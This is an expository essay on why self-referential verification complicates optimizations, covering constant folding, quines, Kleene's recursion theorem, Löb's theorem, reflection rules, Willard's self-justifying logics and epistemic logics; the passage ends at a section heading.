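# Why self-referential verification forbids optimizations that are safe in ordinary software

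## What counts as a safe optimization, and what self-reference adds

An optimization is a change that makes a program, or a check on a program, use fewer computing resources and is meant to preserve what matters about it. Compilers, which translate source code into instructions that a machine can run, make such changes routinely. Programmers also make them by hand, such as by storing an answer to avoid computing it twice, deleting code whose result nobody uses, or replacing a slow sorting routine with a fast one. In ordinary software, someone outside the program justifies the change by comparing the old version with the new one and arguing that the two do the same thing.

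In self-referential verification, a program checks, reads or predicts itself. A proof checker may examine its own code, or a compiler may compile its own next version. In theoretical models, an agent decides whether to hand control to a rewritten copy of itself. Some shortcuts that are routine elsewhere become errors here. Others stay harmless, but the program can no longer justify them. Even a trivial optimization needs more argument than one might expect, so this section starts with ordinary software.

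### The argument for an ordinary optimization

Constant folding is one of the simplest optimizations. Where the source code contains `60 * 60 * 24`, the compiler does the multiplication once, during translation, and writes 86400 into the finished program. Constant propagation extends this to variables. If a variable holds 86400 at some point in the program on every path leading there, the compiler can replace it with the number. These replacements work for every input, but only under certain assumptions. Replacing `0 * x` with 0 is correct for integers but wrong for floating-point numbers, where x may be infinity or "not a number". A compiler that runs on one kind of machine and produces code for another must also do the arithmetic the way the second machine would.

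A rewrite is sound if it never changes the behaviour that matters, while a checker is sound if it never accepts something false. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, gave a full soundness argument for a realistic compiler, CompCert, which handles a large subset of C. The proof is in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs mechanically.

Whether an optimization is safe depends on which behaviour it must preserve. Leroy counts whether a program finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong", together with the trace of its input and output, but not its running time. Requiring the compiled program to have exactly the same possible behaviours as the source would be too strict. C leaves the order of some evaluations open, and the compiler has to pick one. A program that divides by zero and never uses the result can also crash before optimization but run normally afterwards,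 because the compiler has removed the division. So the guarantee is only that, if the source program cannot go wrong, every behaviour of the compiled program is one that the source program could have shown.

Safe(S) ⇒ for every B, if C ⇓ B then S ⇓ B

An even weaker requirement is that the compiled program still meet the specification, even if its behaviour changes. If the specification is only "print a prime number", a source program that prints 7 could be compiled into one that prints 11. Whether an optimization is safe always depends on what it is required to preserve.

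For constant propagation, the compiler first analyses each function. For every register (a slot that holds a value) at every point in the code, it records a known constant, "unknown", or that the program never reaches that point. It then replaces operations on known values with their results, and branches with a known outcome with plain jumps. The proof compares the original and optimized code as they run, one step at a time, and maintains the invariant that the actual value in each register agrees with what the analysis recorded. If this holds before a step, it holds after it, so the constant in the new code is the value the old code would have computed. If the analysis fails to find a solution, the compiler leaves the function unchanged.

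Leroy also describes an easier approach that requires no proof about the compiler. Instead, a separate validator compares S with C after each run. No program can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so the validator must reject C whenever it cannot establish that C behaves like S. It therefore rejects some correct optimizations but never accepts an incorrect one. If the validator itself is proved sound, the guarantee is as strong as for a verified compiler. Either way, the correctness argument is about the program being compiled but does not rely on that program for support.

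Leroy's definition compares whole programs, but an optimizer often replaces a fragment without knowing much about the code around it. The usual standard for fragments is contextual equivalence. A context is a complete program with one hole in it, and two pieces of code are contextually equivalent if swapping one for the other never changes the result, whatever the context. *An Introduction to Logical Relations* (2019) gives the example of a stack, a last-in-first-out store, which one programmer builds from an array and another from a list. If the two are equivalent, any program can use either. This standard also ignores running time. *Interaction Equivalence* (2024) considers a finer version that counts evaluation steps. Counting them strictly would rule out most of the changes people want an optimizer to make, because a fast routine would no longer be equivalent to the slow one it replaces.

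Whether any program can distinguish two pieces of code depends on the language. *Lecture notes on the lambda calculus* (2008) shows that an addition to the language can make two equivalent pieces of code distinguishable, even if neither uses the addition. The example is "parallel or", a function that returns true as soon as either of its two inputs comes out true, even if the other runs forever. PCF, a small language that theorists study, evaluates things in sequence and cannot define this function. A tester written in PCF can take a function, return true if it behaves as a parallel or, and otherwise run forever. No PCF program can make this tester return anything, so an optimizer can soundly replace it with a function that always runs forever. If someone then adds parallel or to the language as a built-in, a program can pass it to the tester and get "true", whereas the replacement would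 still run forever. The optimization is then unsound, even though the code it applied to has not changed.

Giving programs access to source text is an addition of this kind, and a drastic one.

### A program that contains its own text

A quine is a program that prints its own source text without reading it from a file. The obvious attempt, a print command with the program's text inside the quotation marks, never gets anywhere, since the quoted text would have to contain itself. The way round is to store a template once and use it twice. In Python:

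```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The first statement stores the template `s=%r;print(s%%s)` in `s`. The second evaluates `s%s`, which inserts the template into itself, and prints the result. Python replaces `%r` with the template in quotation marks and `%%` with a single `%`. The output is `s=`, then the quoted template, then `;print(s%s)`, which matches the program character for character.

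Now apply constant propagation and folding. The value of s never changes, so `s%s` can have only one value, and an optimizer can work it out in advance:

```
print("s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)")
```

This program prints the same 31 characters as before, so it passes any test that compares outputs. But its own text is 40 characters long and starts with `print`, so it is no longer a quine. The folding was sound by every standard in the previous section, but a quine's output must match its source text, and the optimizer changed the text while preserving the output.

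One might take quines for a curiosity of Python's string formatting. They are a special case of Kleene's second recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. Write ⟦p⟧(x) for the result of running program p on input x. Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, states the theorem in this notation: for every program p that takes two inputs, there is a program p\* such that, for every d,

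⟦p\*⟧(d) = ⟦p⟧(p\*, d)

(If one side runs forever, so does the other.) If p takes a program text as its first input, the theorem gives a program p\* that behaves exactly as p does when that text is p\*'s own. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) states, "We can always write a program in terms of its own source." Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, reports the logician Leo Harrington's version, in which programs are numbers and z̃ is the number of the program one wants: "You need a number z̃? You got it!"

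The proof uses a specialiser, a program spec that takes a two-input program q and a value v. It returns the text of a one-input program with v built in, so that ⟦spec(q, v)⟧(d) = ⟦q⟧(v, d). In practice, spec can just add a line at the top of q that sets the first input to v.

1. Write a program r that, on inputs q and d, first computes spec(q, q) and then runs p on that text and d.
2. Let p\* be spec(r, r).
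3. Running p\* on d is the same as running r on r and d. That computes spec(r, r), which is p\*, and runs p on p\* and d.

This is the quine's template again, with r filling its own gap. The theorem holds for any language that can compute everything computable and has a specialiser, including all the usual programming languages. Programs in such a language can therefore obtain their own text even if the language has no command for reading it.

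The construction also takes little computation. Jones describes a version for a tiny language without loops or tests, in which every program runs in constant time. Using the program's text afterward may take much longer. Amtoft and colleagues, whose experiment Jones recounts, used the theorem to compute factorials by having a program run its own text through an interpreter. To compute n!, the interpreter had to interpret itself n levels deep, which took exponential time. They then added to the language a constant whose value is the text of the running program and a direct call to the interpreter already at work. This reduced the running time to linear, with some overhead. Self-referential programs can therefore be optimized safely, with large gains in speed.

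Another of Jones's examples shows how a sound optimization can stop a program from recognising its own text. By the theorem, there is a program that answers 1 when its input is its own text and 0 otherwise. Suppose a sound optimization changes the program's text. The new program gives the same answer as the old one on every input, so it answers 1 to the old text and 0 to its own. Two optimized copies therefore reject each other. The original also rejects the optimized version, which still accepts the original.

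A programmer who knows the rewrite in advance can write a program whose optimized form is a quine. Moschovakis uses this method to build a Turing machine (the standard simple model of a computer) that outputs itself. A routine transformation, "tidy", turns any machine into one that computes the same thing and leaves only the answer on its tape. Kleene's theorem provides a machine z that outputs the text of tidy(z). Since tidy(z) computes whatever z computes, it also outputs the text of tidy(z), which is its own text. The same method works with any sound optimizer in place of tidy. If a program prints its optimized form, the optimized form does too, and is therefore a quine. But this is only guaranteed for the optimizer the program was written for, and a different optimizer, or a later release of the same one, can break it.

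Optimization cannot change the answers of a program that reads source text but always gives the same answer for two texts that compute the same function. A theorem of Myhill and Shepherdson from 1955, which Moschovakis also proves, implies that such a program does not strictly need the text. A machine that can only query the function's values could compute the same answers, provided it may pursue several possibilities at once, as parallel or does. The theorem does not address efficiency, and reading the text may well be faster. Still, it suggests that the conflict between optimizing code and reading it is hard to design away, because the programs that an optimizer can disturb are the ones that get information from the text that they could not get from the function's behaviour.

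### Proofs about proofs

Many of the systems in later sections act only on formal proofs. A formal system has fixed axioms and fixed rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A formal proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A proof checker is a program that goes through such a list and accepts it if every line obeys the rules, without needing to interpret the sentences.

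Proofs are texts and checking them is a computation, so a system that can describe computations can also describe its own proofs. For a sentence φ, □φ (read "box phi") is the sentence "this system has a proof of φ". If φ is "this routine always returns a sorted list", □φ is instead the claim that some sequence of lines passes the proof checker and ends in φ. The template trick works for sentences as well as programs, so a sentence can mention its own proof.

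When people rely on a proof, they infer φ from □φ, which means trusting the system that produced the proof. Löb's theorem, which the next section covers, limits a system's ability to justify the same step about itself.

### The checker that skips what it has approved

A hypothetical checker, version A, reads source files and approves a file only if the program in it never writes outside its own folder. It rejects any file it cannot verify. Checking is slow, so A caches the exact text of every file it approves and skips the check for any file whose text is already in the cache.

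This is a good optimization for ordinary files. A is correct, so any text it approves has the property, and only text that A has approved enters the cache. The property depends only on the text, which has not changed, so a second check would give the same verdict and can be skipped safely.

Then the developers discover that A misses writes made through a link, a file that points to another place on the disk. They fix the bug in version B and submit B's source to A like any other file. A approves it, the cache records the approval, and B replaces A but keeps using the same cache. That cache also contains A's approval of a file that writes through a link. B would reject the file if it checked it, but it relies on the cached approval, so the file stays approved even though the bug is fixed.

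B's own entry is worse. Suppose B's source has the fault that A fails to detect, and writes through a link over something outside its folder, perhaps the cache. A doesn't catch the fault, and neither does B, because it skips its own file, which is on the approved list. Wrongly approving an ordinary file lets in one bad file, but wrongly approving a checker puts every later approval in doubt. The argument for skipping assumed that the checker is correct, which is what checking this file was supposed to establish.

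Real tools avoid the first half of the problem by tying the cache to the tool that filled it. mypy, which checks Python programs for type errors, reuses stored results to save time but by default ignores any that a different version of mypy produced. (The flag `--skip-version-check` turns this check off.) Every upgrade therefore requires a full recheck, and some tools repeat work even without an upgrade. ccache, which stores compilation results, by default identifies the compiler by its file size and modification time. On servers that set up a fresh machine for each test run, the modification time can change with every run, so the stored results never match. A code change proposed in February 2023, *ci: Make ccache hashing content of compiler binary*, has ccache identify the compiler by its contents instead. Even then, ccache treats a rebuilt compiler that behaves identically but differs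 by a byte as a different compiler.

Emptying the cache lets B check its own source from scratch, but B's approval would not show that B is reliable, because a checker that approves everything would also approve its own source.

Suppose instead that A is correct and B differs from it only in speed. Skipping is then harmless, and an outsider who knows that A is correct can conclude this. But if A accepts only what it can prove, it would have to prove that everything it approves is fine, which means inferring φ from □φ for every φ it might approve.

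### Three ways a shortcut fails

The examples so far fail for different reasons, and the word "forbids" changes its meaning from one to the next.

1. The shortcut makes the system accept something false. Version B skips a file that writes through a link, because version A once approved it. "Forbids" has its everyday force: anyone who takes the shortcut gets wrong results, and a cleverer proof would not help.
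2. The shortcut is correct, but the system cannot prove so from inside. A faultless checker cannot establish that all its approvals are right, and so cannot license a successor that relies on them. "Forbids" means only that a system which waits for its own proof will wait forever. Someone outside, with stronger assumptions, may still give permission, and a theorem of this kind is no evidence that the shortcut is dangerous.
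3. The shortcut changes code that other code reads and reacts to. An optimizer speeds up the program that recognises its own text, and its copies stop recognising each other. "Forbids" depends on who is reading: the same rewrite is fine if nobody looks at the text, or if every reader treats equivalent texts alike.

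## Theorems about logics that judge their own proofs

Suppose a program accepts a sentence φ only when it has a formal proof of φ, but finding that proof would take too long. One shortcut is to show by a quicker argument that a proof exists, then accept φ without producing the proof. *On Explicit Reflection in Theorem Proving and Formal Verification* (Artemov, 1999) lists several theorem provers that had or planned such a mechanism, including HOL and Nuprl. The difficulty arises when the same system is used both to show that a proof of φ exists and to define what counts as a proof.

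The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA's statements are only about numbers, but any text can be coded as a number, just as a file on a disk can be read as one long binary number. So □φ can be written as the arithmetic statement "there is a number that codes a proof of φ".

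### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system T can prove □φ → φ about its own proofs only if it already proves φ. The argument uses three facts about provability, known as the derivability conditions. In what follows, ⊢ φ means "T proves φ".

- D1: if ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □φ. Given an actual proof, T can run the proof checker on it and record the result.
- D2: ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). A proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ combine into a proof of ψ.
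- D3: ⊢ □φ → □□φ. This is D1 again, now proved inside T.

The template trick from quines supplies the other ingredient. For any φ there is a sentence L such that ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ), so L amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Now assume ⊢ □φ → φ. The philosopher Graham Priest, in an essay for Inference (2021), gives essentially this derivation:

1. ⊢ L → (□L → φ), which is half of the equivalence that defines L.
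2. ⊢ □(L → (□L → φ)), from line 1 by D1.
3. ⊢ □L → □(□L → φ), from line 2 by D2.
4. ⊢ □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 3 by D2 again.
5. ⊢ □L → □□L, by D3.
6. ⊢ □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. ⊢ □L → φ, from line 6 and the assumption.
8. ⊢ L, from line 7 and the other half of the equivalence.
9. ⊢ □L, from line 8 by D1.
10. ⊢ φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The proof doesn't use the assumption until line 7. By then, T has proved that a proof of L would yield a proof of φ, which holds for any φ. The assumption lets T infer φ from "φ is provable", which is the step needed to prove L.

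The result is odd because, if T proves only truths, every instance of □φ → φ is true, yet T proves only those instances where it also proves φ. The theorem also answers a question from the logician Leon Henkin, who asked whether a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability is provable. T proves □H → H, so by the theorem it proves H.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) is older than Löb's theorem but follows from it as a special case. Let φ be a contradiction such as 0 = 1, written ⊥. Then □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, "T has no proof of a contradiction", which is the usual formula for the consistency of T, Con(T). If T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem T proves ⊥. So a consistent system that meets the three conditions cannot prove its own consistency formula.

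Priest is interested in how close this comes to a paradox. If "provable" is replaced by "true" in L, nearly the same steps prove any φ, true or false. This is Curry's paradox. The usual response is to restrict what one may assume about truth and leave Löb's proof alone. Priest finds that unsatisfying, because the instances of □φ → φ seem true by the meaning of "prove", and an axiom system ought to be able to capture them. Some arithmetics do prove all of them, along with every truth of ordinary arithmetic. They rest on a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything, and they give up modus ponens, the rule that takes A and A → B to B. They also prove some contradictions, so they seem a poor choice for a checker whose one job is never to accept something false.

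### One proof, a rule and a general axiom

Löb's theorem concerns a general claim about all of a system's proofs. Much of what people do with proofs needs less than that.

Suppose a program has a candidate proof t, and let [t]φ mean "t is a proof of φ". Artemov shows that T proves [t]φ → φ for every particular t and φ. If the proof checker accepts t as a proof of φ, then T proves φ and therefore the implication. If the checker rejects t, T can prove that [t]φ is false, because checking is a finite computation, and an implication with a false first half is true. Artemov calls this explicit reflection. It doesn't require assuming that T is consistent, and an algorithm can write out the proof of [t]φ → φ in each case.

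T proves each case by a separate computation, but □φ → φ is a single sentence about every number t that might code a proof. T can prove every case without proving that sentence.

Explicit reflection is enough to justify one optimization. Suppose the users of a theorem prover want to replace a long routine derivation with a new rule of inference, "from A infer B". They write a function f that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and prove in T that f does this. Anyone can then use f to expand a proof that uses the new rule into an ordinary one. If the users prove only □A → □B, they have shown that B has a proof if A does, but not how to get it. Artemov shows that adding rules on this weaker basis is safe exactly when the shortcut from □φ to φ is safe.

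That shortcut can be a rule that infers φ once T has proved □φ. The rule is weaker than the axiom □φ → φ because it applies only when T has proved □φ, not when □φ is just assumed. If T proves □φ only when φ has a proof, the rule adds no theorems, because any φ it infers was already a theorem. Artemov's sufficient condition for this is ω-consistency, which means that T never proves "some number has property P" while also proving that 0 lacks P, that 1 lacks P, and so on for every number.

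Consistency alone is not enough. Let T be PA plus the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot refute this axiom, so T is also consistent. But T proves that 0 = 1 has a proof in PA, and therefore in T, since T contains PA. Applying the rule then gives 0 = 1.

If PA's axioms are true of the numbers, the rule adds no theorems to PA, but PA cannot prove this. It would have to prove □□φ → □φ for every φ, including □□⊥ → □⊥ when φ is ⊥. That instance has the form □ψ → ψ, with □⊥ as ψ, so by Löb's theorem, if PA proved it, PA would also prove □⊥, its own inconsistency, which no ω-consistent system does.

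An outsider can justify the rule, but this takes more than a belief that T is consistent. An outsider who accepts both ¬□⊥ (T is consistent) and □□⊥ → □⊥ (the rule is safe for ⊥) must also accept ¬□□⊥, which means that T remains consistent when Con(T) is added as an axiom. Repeating the step gives the consistency of every system reached by adding consistency axioms in this way finitely many times. Artemov uses this to argue that the rule has hidden drawbacks, and recommends that designers of theorem provers build in explicit reflection where they can.

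T is inconsistent if it has □φ → φ as an axiom for every φ, where □ refers to provability in T with these axioms included. To see this, take a sentence G that T proves equivalent to ¬□G, as Gödel did. In T, □G implies G by the axiom, and G implies ¬□G, so T proves ¬□G. T therefore proves G, and by D1 it also proves □G, which contradicts ¬□G. The argument needs only D1 and one instance of the axiom. Choosing the instances carefully does not help much, because by Löb's theorem, adding □φ → φ for a single φ, where □ refers to the enlarged system, has the same effect as adding φ itself, whether or not φ is true.

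If the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) are true, then so is every instance of "if PA proves a statement, that statement is true". Adding all these instances to PA as axioms therefore gives a stronger system that is still sound. But the new system has no such axioms about its own proofs, and agents reasoning about their successors run into this gap.

A recent dispute over Gödel's second theorem concerns the same difference between each proof and all proofs. In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) argues that Con(PA) is not what David Hilbert meant by consistency, and that PA can formalize a proof of its own consistency in Hilbert's sense. In *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, Grobner (2026) extends the method to many other systems, including ZF, the usual axioms of set theory. Given any derivation d, a simple program collects the finitely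 many axioms that d uses and turns the system's own proof that they are consistent into a proof that d does not derive a contradiction.

Gödel's theorem about the formula Con(T) still holds, but Artemov concludes that his result removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI. That seems fair for a program that has a specific d to check, though explicit reflection already covered much of that case. The shortcut, however, requires getting from "for every d, T proves that d is not a proof of 0 = 1" to "no d is a proof of 0 = 1". That step infers truth from provability for every d at once, which is the inference that was missing to begin with.

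### How much the shortcut saves

In 2007 Rob Arthan, who works on mechanized theorem proving, asked on a mailing list whether a rule like Nuprl's could shorten proofs. He wanted to know whether, for a given factor N, there is a sentence φ such that a proof of □φ is N times shorter than any proof of φ. The logician Rohit Parikh had answered a stronger question in 1971. Buss reports in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh* that the gap between the two lengths can be as large as any primitive recursive function of the shorter length. Those are the functions that a program can compute if it fixes the number of repetitions of each loop before the loop starts, and they include towers of exponentials of any height.

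Solovay's (2007) reply to Arthan, in *Reflection Principles and Proof Speed-up*, contains a short example. Let J(0) = 0 and J(n + 1) = 2 to the power J(n). The first values are 0, 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the next has 19,729 digits. The template trick then gives a sentence Φ equivalent to "no PA-proof of Φ has a code number below J(1000)".

Φ has no proof in PA with a code number below J(1000). If it had one, we could check that proof within PA, so PA would also prove that Φ is false and would be inconsistent.

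But □Φ does have a short proof. If some number below J(1000) codes a proof of Φ, then Φ is provable. If none does, then checking each of these numbers and recording that it fails produces a gigantic proof of Φ. PA can formalize this argument in a proof of □Φ whose code number is below J(10), on Solovay's estimate, while any proof of Φ itself has a code number of at least J(1000). The same construction works with any computable function that PA can prove to be defined everywhere.

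So there is no useful general limit on how much the rule can shorten proofs. But Φ was built to have this property, and the argument gives no reason to think that the theorems people want to prove have proofs that shrink like this.

The other way to get shorter proofs is to move to a stronger system. Gödel stated in 1936 that second-order arithmetic, which also covers sets of numbers, has unboundedly shorter proofs of some theorems of PA, and that the same happens at each further level. He gave no proof, but Parikh proved the first case in 1973, and Buss explains how. For each n, take the sentence "PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with at most n steps". Second-order arithmetic can prove Con(PA) once and derive each of these sentences in a few more steps, so one fixed bound on the number of steps holds for every n.

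In PA no fixed bound works. Parikh showed that if PA proves A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, each in at most k steps, then it also proves "A(n) for all n". A fixed bound would therefore let PA prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Parikh's result was for a version of PA in which addition and multiplication are relations. Buss's *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994) contains the first publicly known proof of Gödel's claim for the usual version, in which both are functions.

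The number of steps in a proof can be a misleading measure of the work needed to check it, and Parikh had to exclude a trick that exploits this. The trick gives PA a new set of axioms, each of the form "A, and k = k", where k is the code number of an ordinary proof of A. Every theorem then has a proof of a few steps, but checking it takes no less work, because to recognize such an axiom the checker must decode k and check the old proof.

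Relying on second-order arithmetic also takes more trust than relying on the rule, because second-order arithmetic proves new theorems that its users must trust as well. When added to a system that is right about which proofs exist, the rule yields only theorems that the system could already prove.

### What a logic must give up to certify itself

Gödel's second theorem applies to systems strong enough to carry out its argument. The logician Dan Willard spent decades looking for systems just below that strength, starting with a first paper in 1993. In *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (2013), Willard calls a system self-justifying if it is consistent and one of its theorems states that it is consistent.

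The first half is easy, because the template trick lets one write an axiom to the effect that "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this one" and add it to the system. Usually the enlarged system is then inconsistent, because it is strong enough for Gödel's argument and now proves its own consistency, which no consistent system of that strength can do. The hard part was to find systems weak enough to stay consistent when the axiom is added.

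The first axiom dropped from these logics is the one stating that any two numbers have a product. Willard explains why by comparing two sequences that both start at 2. Doubling n times gives a number with about n binary digits, while squaring n times gives 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which has about 2ⁿ digits. Either number can be defined in n short lines. Gödel's argument requires a number that codes a text containing that number's own definition. The number produced by squaring has plenty of digits to code its n lines, but the one produced by doubling has too few, even at two digits per line. This is only the intuition, and the proof is much longer.

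Willard's systems therefore keep addition and treat multiplication as a relation. They can verify by division that 6 times 7 is 42, but they cannot prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

The second loss is the free use of lemmas. In an ordinary proof, one can prove a lemma φ, then show φ → ψ, and conclude ψ. The whole proof is about as long as the two parts combined, however often the lemma is used later. Logicians call this step a cut. Willard's systems use semantic tableaux, which have no cut. To prove ψ in a tableau, one assumes ¬ψ and breaks it and the axioms into their parts, branching where there are alternatives, until every branch contains some sentence and its negation. Tableaux prove the same theorems from the same axioms as ordinary logic, but the proofs can be far longer.

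Lemmas cause trouble because they bring back the fast growth. Operation i multiplies a number by 2 to the power 2ⁱ, so performing it twice is the same as performing operation i + 1 once. The system can therefore use the lemma "operation i gives a result for every number" to prove the same for operation i + 1 in a few steps. After n rounds, it has proved that a number with about 2ⁿ digits exists, although none of its axioms involves products of arbitrary numbers.

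The lemmas in this argument have the form "for every v there is a w such that...". Willard's systems can safely use simpler lemmas, which make a claim about every number, or about some number, as long as a bounded computation can check the claim for each one. If a system with addition can also use lemmas one level more complex, it cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

*How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Willard, 2020) describes an optimization that self-reference makes unsafe. The law of excluded middle is the schema φ ∨ ¬φ, "φ or not φ". In a tableau system, each instance is a theorem with a short proof. Making every instance an axiom lets proofs use it without deriving it each time. This is safe in an ordinary system because the instances were already theorems, so the set of theorems stays the same.

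Allowing proofs to branch on φ ∨ ¬φ also lets them use lemmas. A proof of ψ can have a proof of φ → ψ attached under the φ branch and a proof of φ attached under the ¬φ branch. Both branches end in contradictions, and the whole proof is about as long as the two attached proofs combined. A self-justifying system has an axiom about its own proofs, and that axiom now covers these shorter proofs. Willard shows that the system becomes inconsistent as soon as it can prove the usual algebraic laws for addition and multiplication, although the same change would be sound in a system that contained no statement about itself.

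Willard grants that the lack of products and general lemmas is a serious drawback, but replies that the systems keep more than one would expect. They can prove, in translated form, every theorem of PA that makes a checkable claim about all numbers. "This routine never returns an unsorted list" is a claim of that kind. The systems get these theorems from axioms of the form "if PA has a proof of φ, then φ", which apply the reflection principle to PA rather than to the system itself.

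They can also prove that floating-point multiplication, which computers use for most numerical work, always gives a result. It rounds the answer so that it has no more digits than the inputs. Another version of multiplication returns the left and right halves of the product as two separate numbers. By contrast, squaring 2 a hundred times without rounding or splitting the result gives a number with about 10³⁰ binary digits, which is too long to store.

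The reply works well for arithmetic but less well for proofs about programs. "This program finishes on every input" means that for every input there is a running time, and Willard's systems aren't guaranteed to keep claims of that form. Proofs also get longer without general lemmas. Willard mentions another style of proof, in some cases exponentially slower than tableaux, that can allow even multiplication to be restored, so a system can regain some strength by giving up more speed.

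A finite version replaces the infinitely many axioms about PA with a single axiom, but it proves only a coded counterpart of each theorem. PA can prove that the counterpart and the original are equivalent, but the weak system sometimes cannot. The system's consistency is also still assumed as an axiom. The reason to believe that axiom is Willard's separate proof that the system is consistent if the axioms of the base theory are true, so someone who doubts PA learns nothing from the axiom itself.

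*A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (Pakhomov, 2019) describes a theory that needs no self-referential axiom to prove a natural formula for its own consistency, with ordinary proofs that can use lemmas. The theory proves that each particular set built up from finitely many pieces exists, but any finite selection of its axioms is true in some finite world, so no finite selection requires infinitely many objects.

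Giving up induction alone is not enough to let a theory prove its own consistency. Robinson arithmetic (Q) has no induction, only a handful of axioms for the next number, addition and multiplication. Pavel Pudlák proved that no consistent theory that interprets Q proves its own consistency. *On a Theorem by Bezboruah & Shepherdson* (2026) sketches the reason for Q itself. Inside Q, one can define a range of numbers on which a stronger theory holds, and that theory is strong enough for Gödel's argument. If Q proved its own consistency, the consistency statement would also hold on that range, and Gödel's argument would apply there.

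### Logics of knowledge and belief

Logicians also use operators like □ to model reasoners, writing Kφ for "the agent knows φ" and Bφ for "the agent believes φ". In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) examines what happens to these logics when the agent can reason about self-referential sentences. The derivability condition D1 becomes necessitation, the rule that the agent knows every theorem. D2 lets the agent draw conclusions from what it knows. D3 becomes positive introspection, the rule that an agent that knows φ knows that it knows φ. Löb's theorem holds for such an agent if all three conditions do.

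The most common logic of knowledge, S5, has a truth axiom, Kφ → φ, since nobody can know a falsehood. It also has negative introspection, meaning that an agent that does not know φ knows that it does not. Together these imply positive introspection, meaning that an agent that knows φ knows that it does. Löb's theorem then applies to the truth axiom and makes every φ a theorem. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's logic of knowledge, S4, has positive but not negative introspection, and every φ becomes a theorem there in the same way.

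Beliefs can be false, so the standard logic of belief, KD45, has no truth axiom. It requires only that the agent never believe a contradiction, written ¬B⊥. This is again equivalent to B⊥ → ⊥, so ⊥ follows by Löb's theorem. The derivation is that of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, with belief in place of proof.

Ahrenbach fixes the problem by dropping positive introspection, so an agent that believes φ need not believe that it believes φ. The fix also requires dropping negative introspection about belief, which would restore positive introspection. Ahrenbach replaces them with a weaker axiom, "Reasonable Belief", under which the agent believes φ only if it does not also believe that it fails to know φ. Ahrenbach rejects a stronger axiom under which the agent takes all its beliefs to be knowledge. That axiom would restore positive introspection and is also immodest.

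The repair blocks the derivation of Löb's theorem for belief, and Ahrenbach gives a small model in which the theorem fails. The logic of knowledge is still inconsistent if its language contains a sentence G equivalent to "the agent does not know G", and Ahrenbach insists that a logic for humanlike agents should allow such sentences. The earlier argument about G still works without introspection, because it uses only the truth axiom and necessitation, which the repair keeps. If the agent knew G, then G would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know G. That makes G a theorem, and by necessitation the agent knows it, which is a contradiction. Saving the logic of knowledge would also require weakening the truth axiom or necessitation. Ahrenbach considers giving up the truth axiom but declines, because that would break with the whole philosophical tradition about knowledge.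 The argument does not apply to belief, since a believed sentence need not be true.

### Which systems the theorems cover

Theorems like Löb's apply to any system that meets their conditions, however cleverly it is programmed. In *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*, Popescu and Traytel used Isabelle/HOL, which checked every step, to work out which assumptions each version of Gödel's theorems needs. A system that lacks one of the usual conditions does not always escape the theorems. Robert Jeroslow showed that one of the derivability conditions is redundant for the second theorem. *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) proves a version of that theorem from the derivability condition D3 and a single further requirement, that equivalent sentences have equivalent provability statements.

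The wording of the consistency claim matters too. "There is no proof of a contradiction" and "no sentence is provable along with its negation" are equivalent when viewed from outside the system, but Popescu and Traytel point out that the corresponding formulas need not be equivalent inside it.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether a particular system meets the conditions. In the late 1990s, Buss listed as an open question whether a well-known weak arithmetic, which allows induction only for formulas with bounded quantifiers, could express provability in a way that satisfies D3. Other systems clearly do not meet the conditions. *HOL in HOL* (2026) uses Isabelle/HOL, which is based on higher-order logic, to prove the consistency of a version of higher-order logic that lacks the axiom that there are infinitely many things. Gödel's theorem does not apply because this version cannot interpret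 arithmetic.

The theorems also give no reason to distrust a tool that never takes the shortcut. A proof checker that accepts only complete proofs, checked line by line, relies on explicit reflection at most. A checker that uses the rule from □φ to φ, as the prover Milawa does, needs an outside reason to trust that rule, and such reasons exist. In either case, a theorem about the logic doesn't rule out a bug in the program that implements it.

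## Theorems about programming languages in which code can read code

Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own proofs. Programs that read source text raise a more basic problem, because they make previously correct rewrites incorrect. Programming-language theorists describe the extent of this problem using an exact version of contextual equivalence.

### The test for a local rewrite

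For a context C (a program with a hole in it), C[T] is the program with the code T in the hole. Write P ↦* V if program P runs and ends with the observable result V, such as a number. Two pieces of code are contextually equivalent, T₁ ≅ T₂, if this holds:

for every context C and every result V, C[T₁] ↦* V if and only if C[T₂] ↦* V

Felleisen's *On the Expressive Power of Programming Languages* uses a version of equivalence that compares only whether the two programs stop, not their results. In many languages, both versions count the same pieces of code as equivalent. For example, a program that stops if the code's value is 3 and loops forever otherwise can distinguish code that returns 3 from code that returns 4.

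A compiler can safely replace T₁ with T₂ everywhere only if the two are equivalent. If they aren't, they give different results in some context, and the replacement breaks any program that Contains that context. Shutt (2010), in *Fexprs as the basis of Lisp function application*, adds that a good theory for an optimizer equates many expressions using a few general rules, because a compiler can search for places to apply them. One such rule replaces a function call with the function's body, with the argument filled in.

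### Procedures that receive source text

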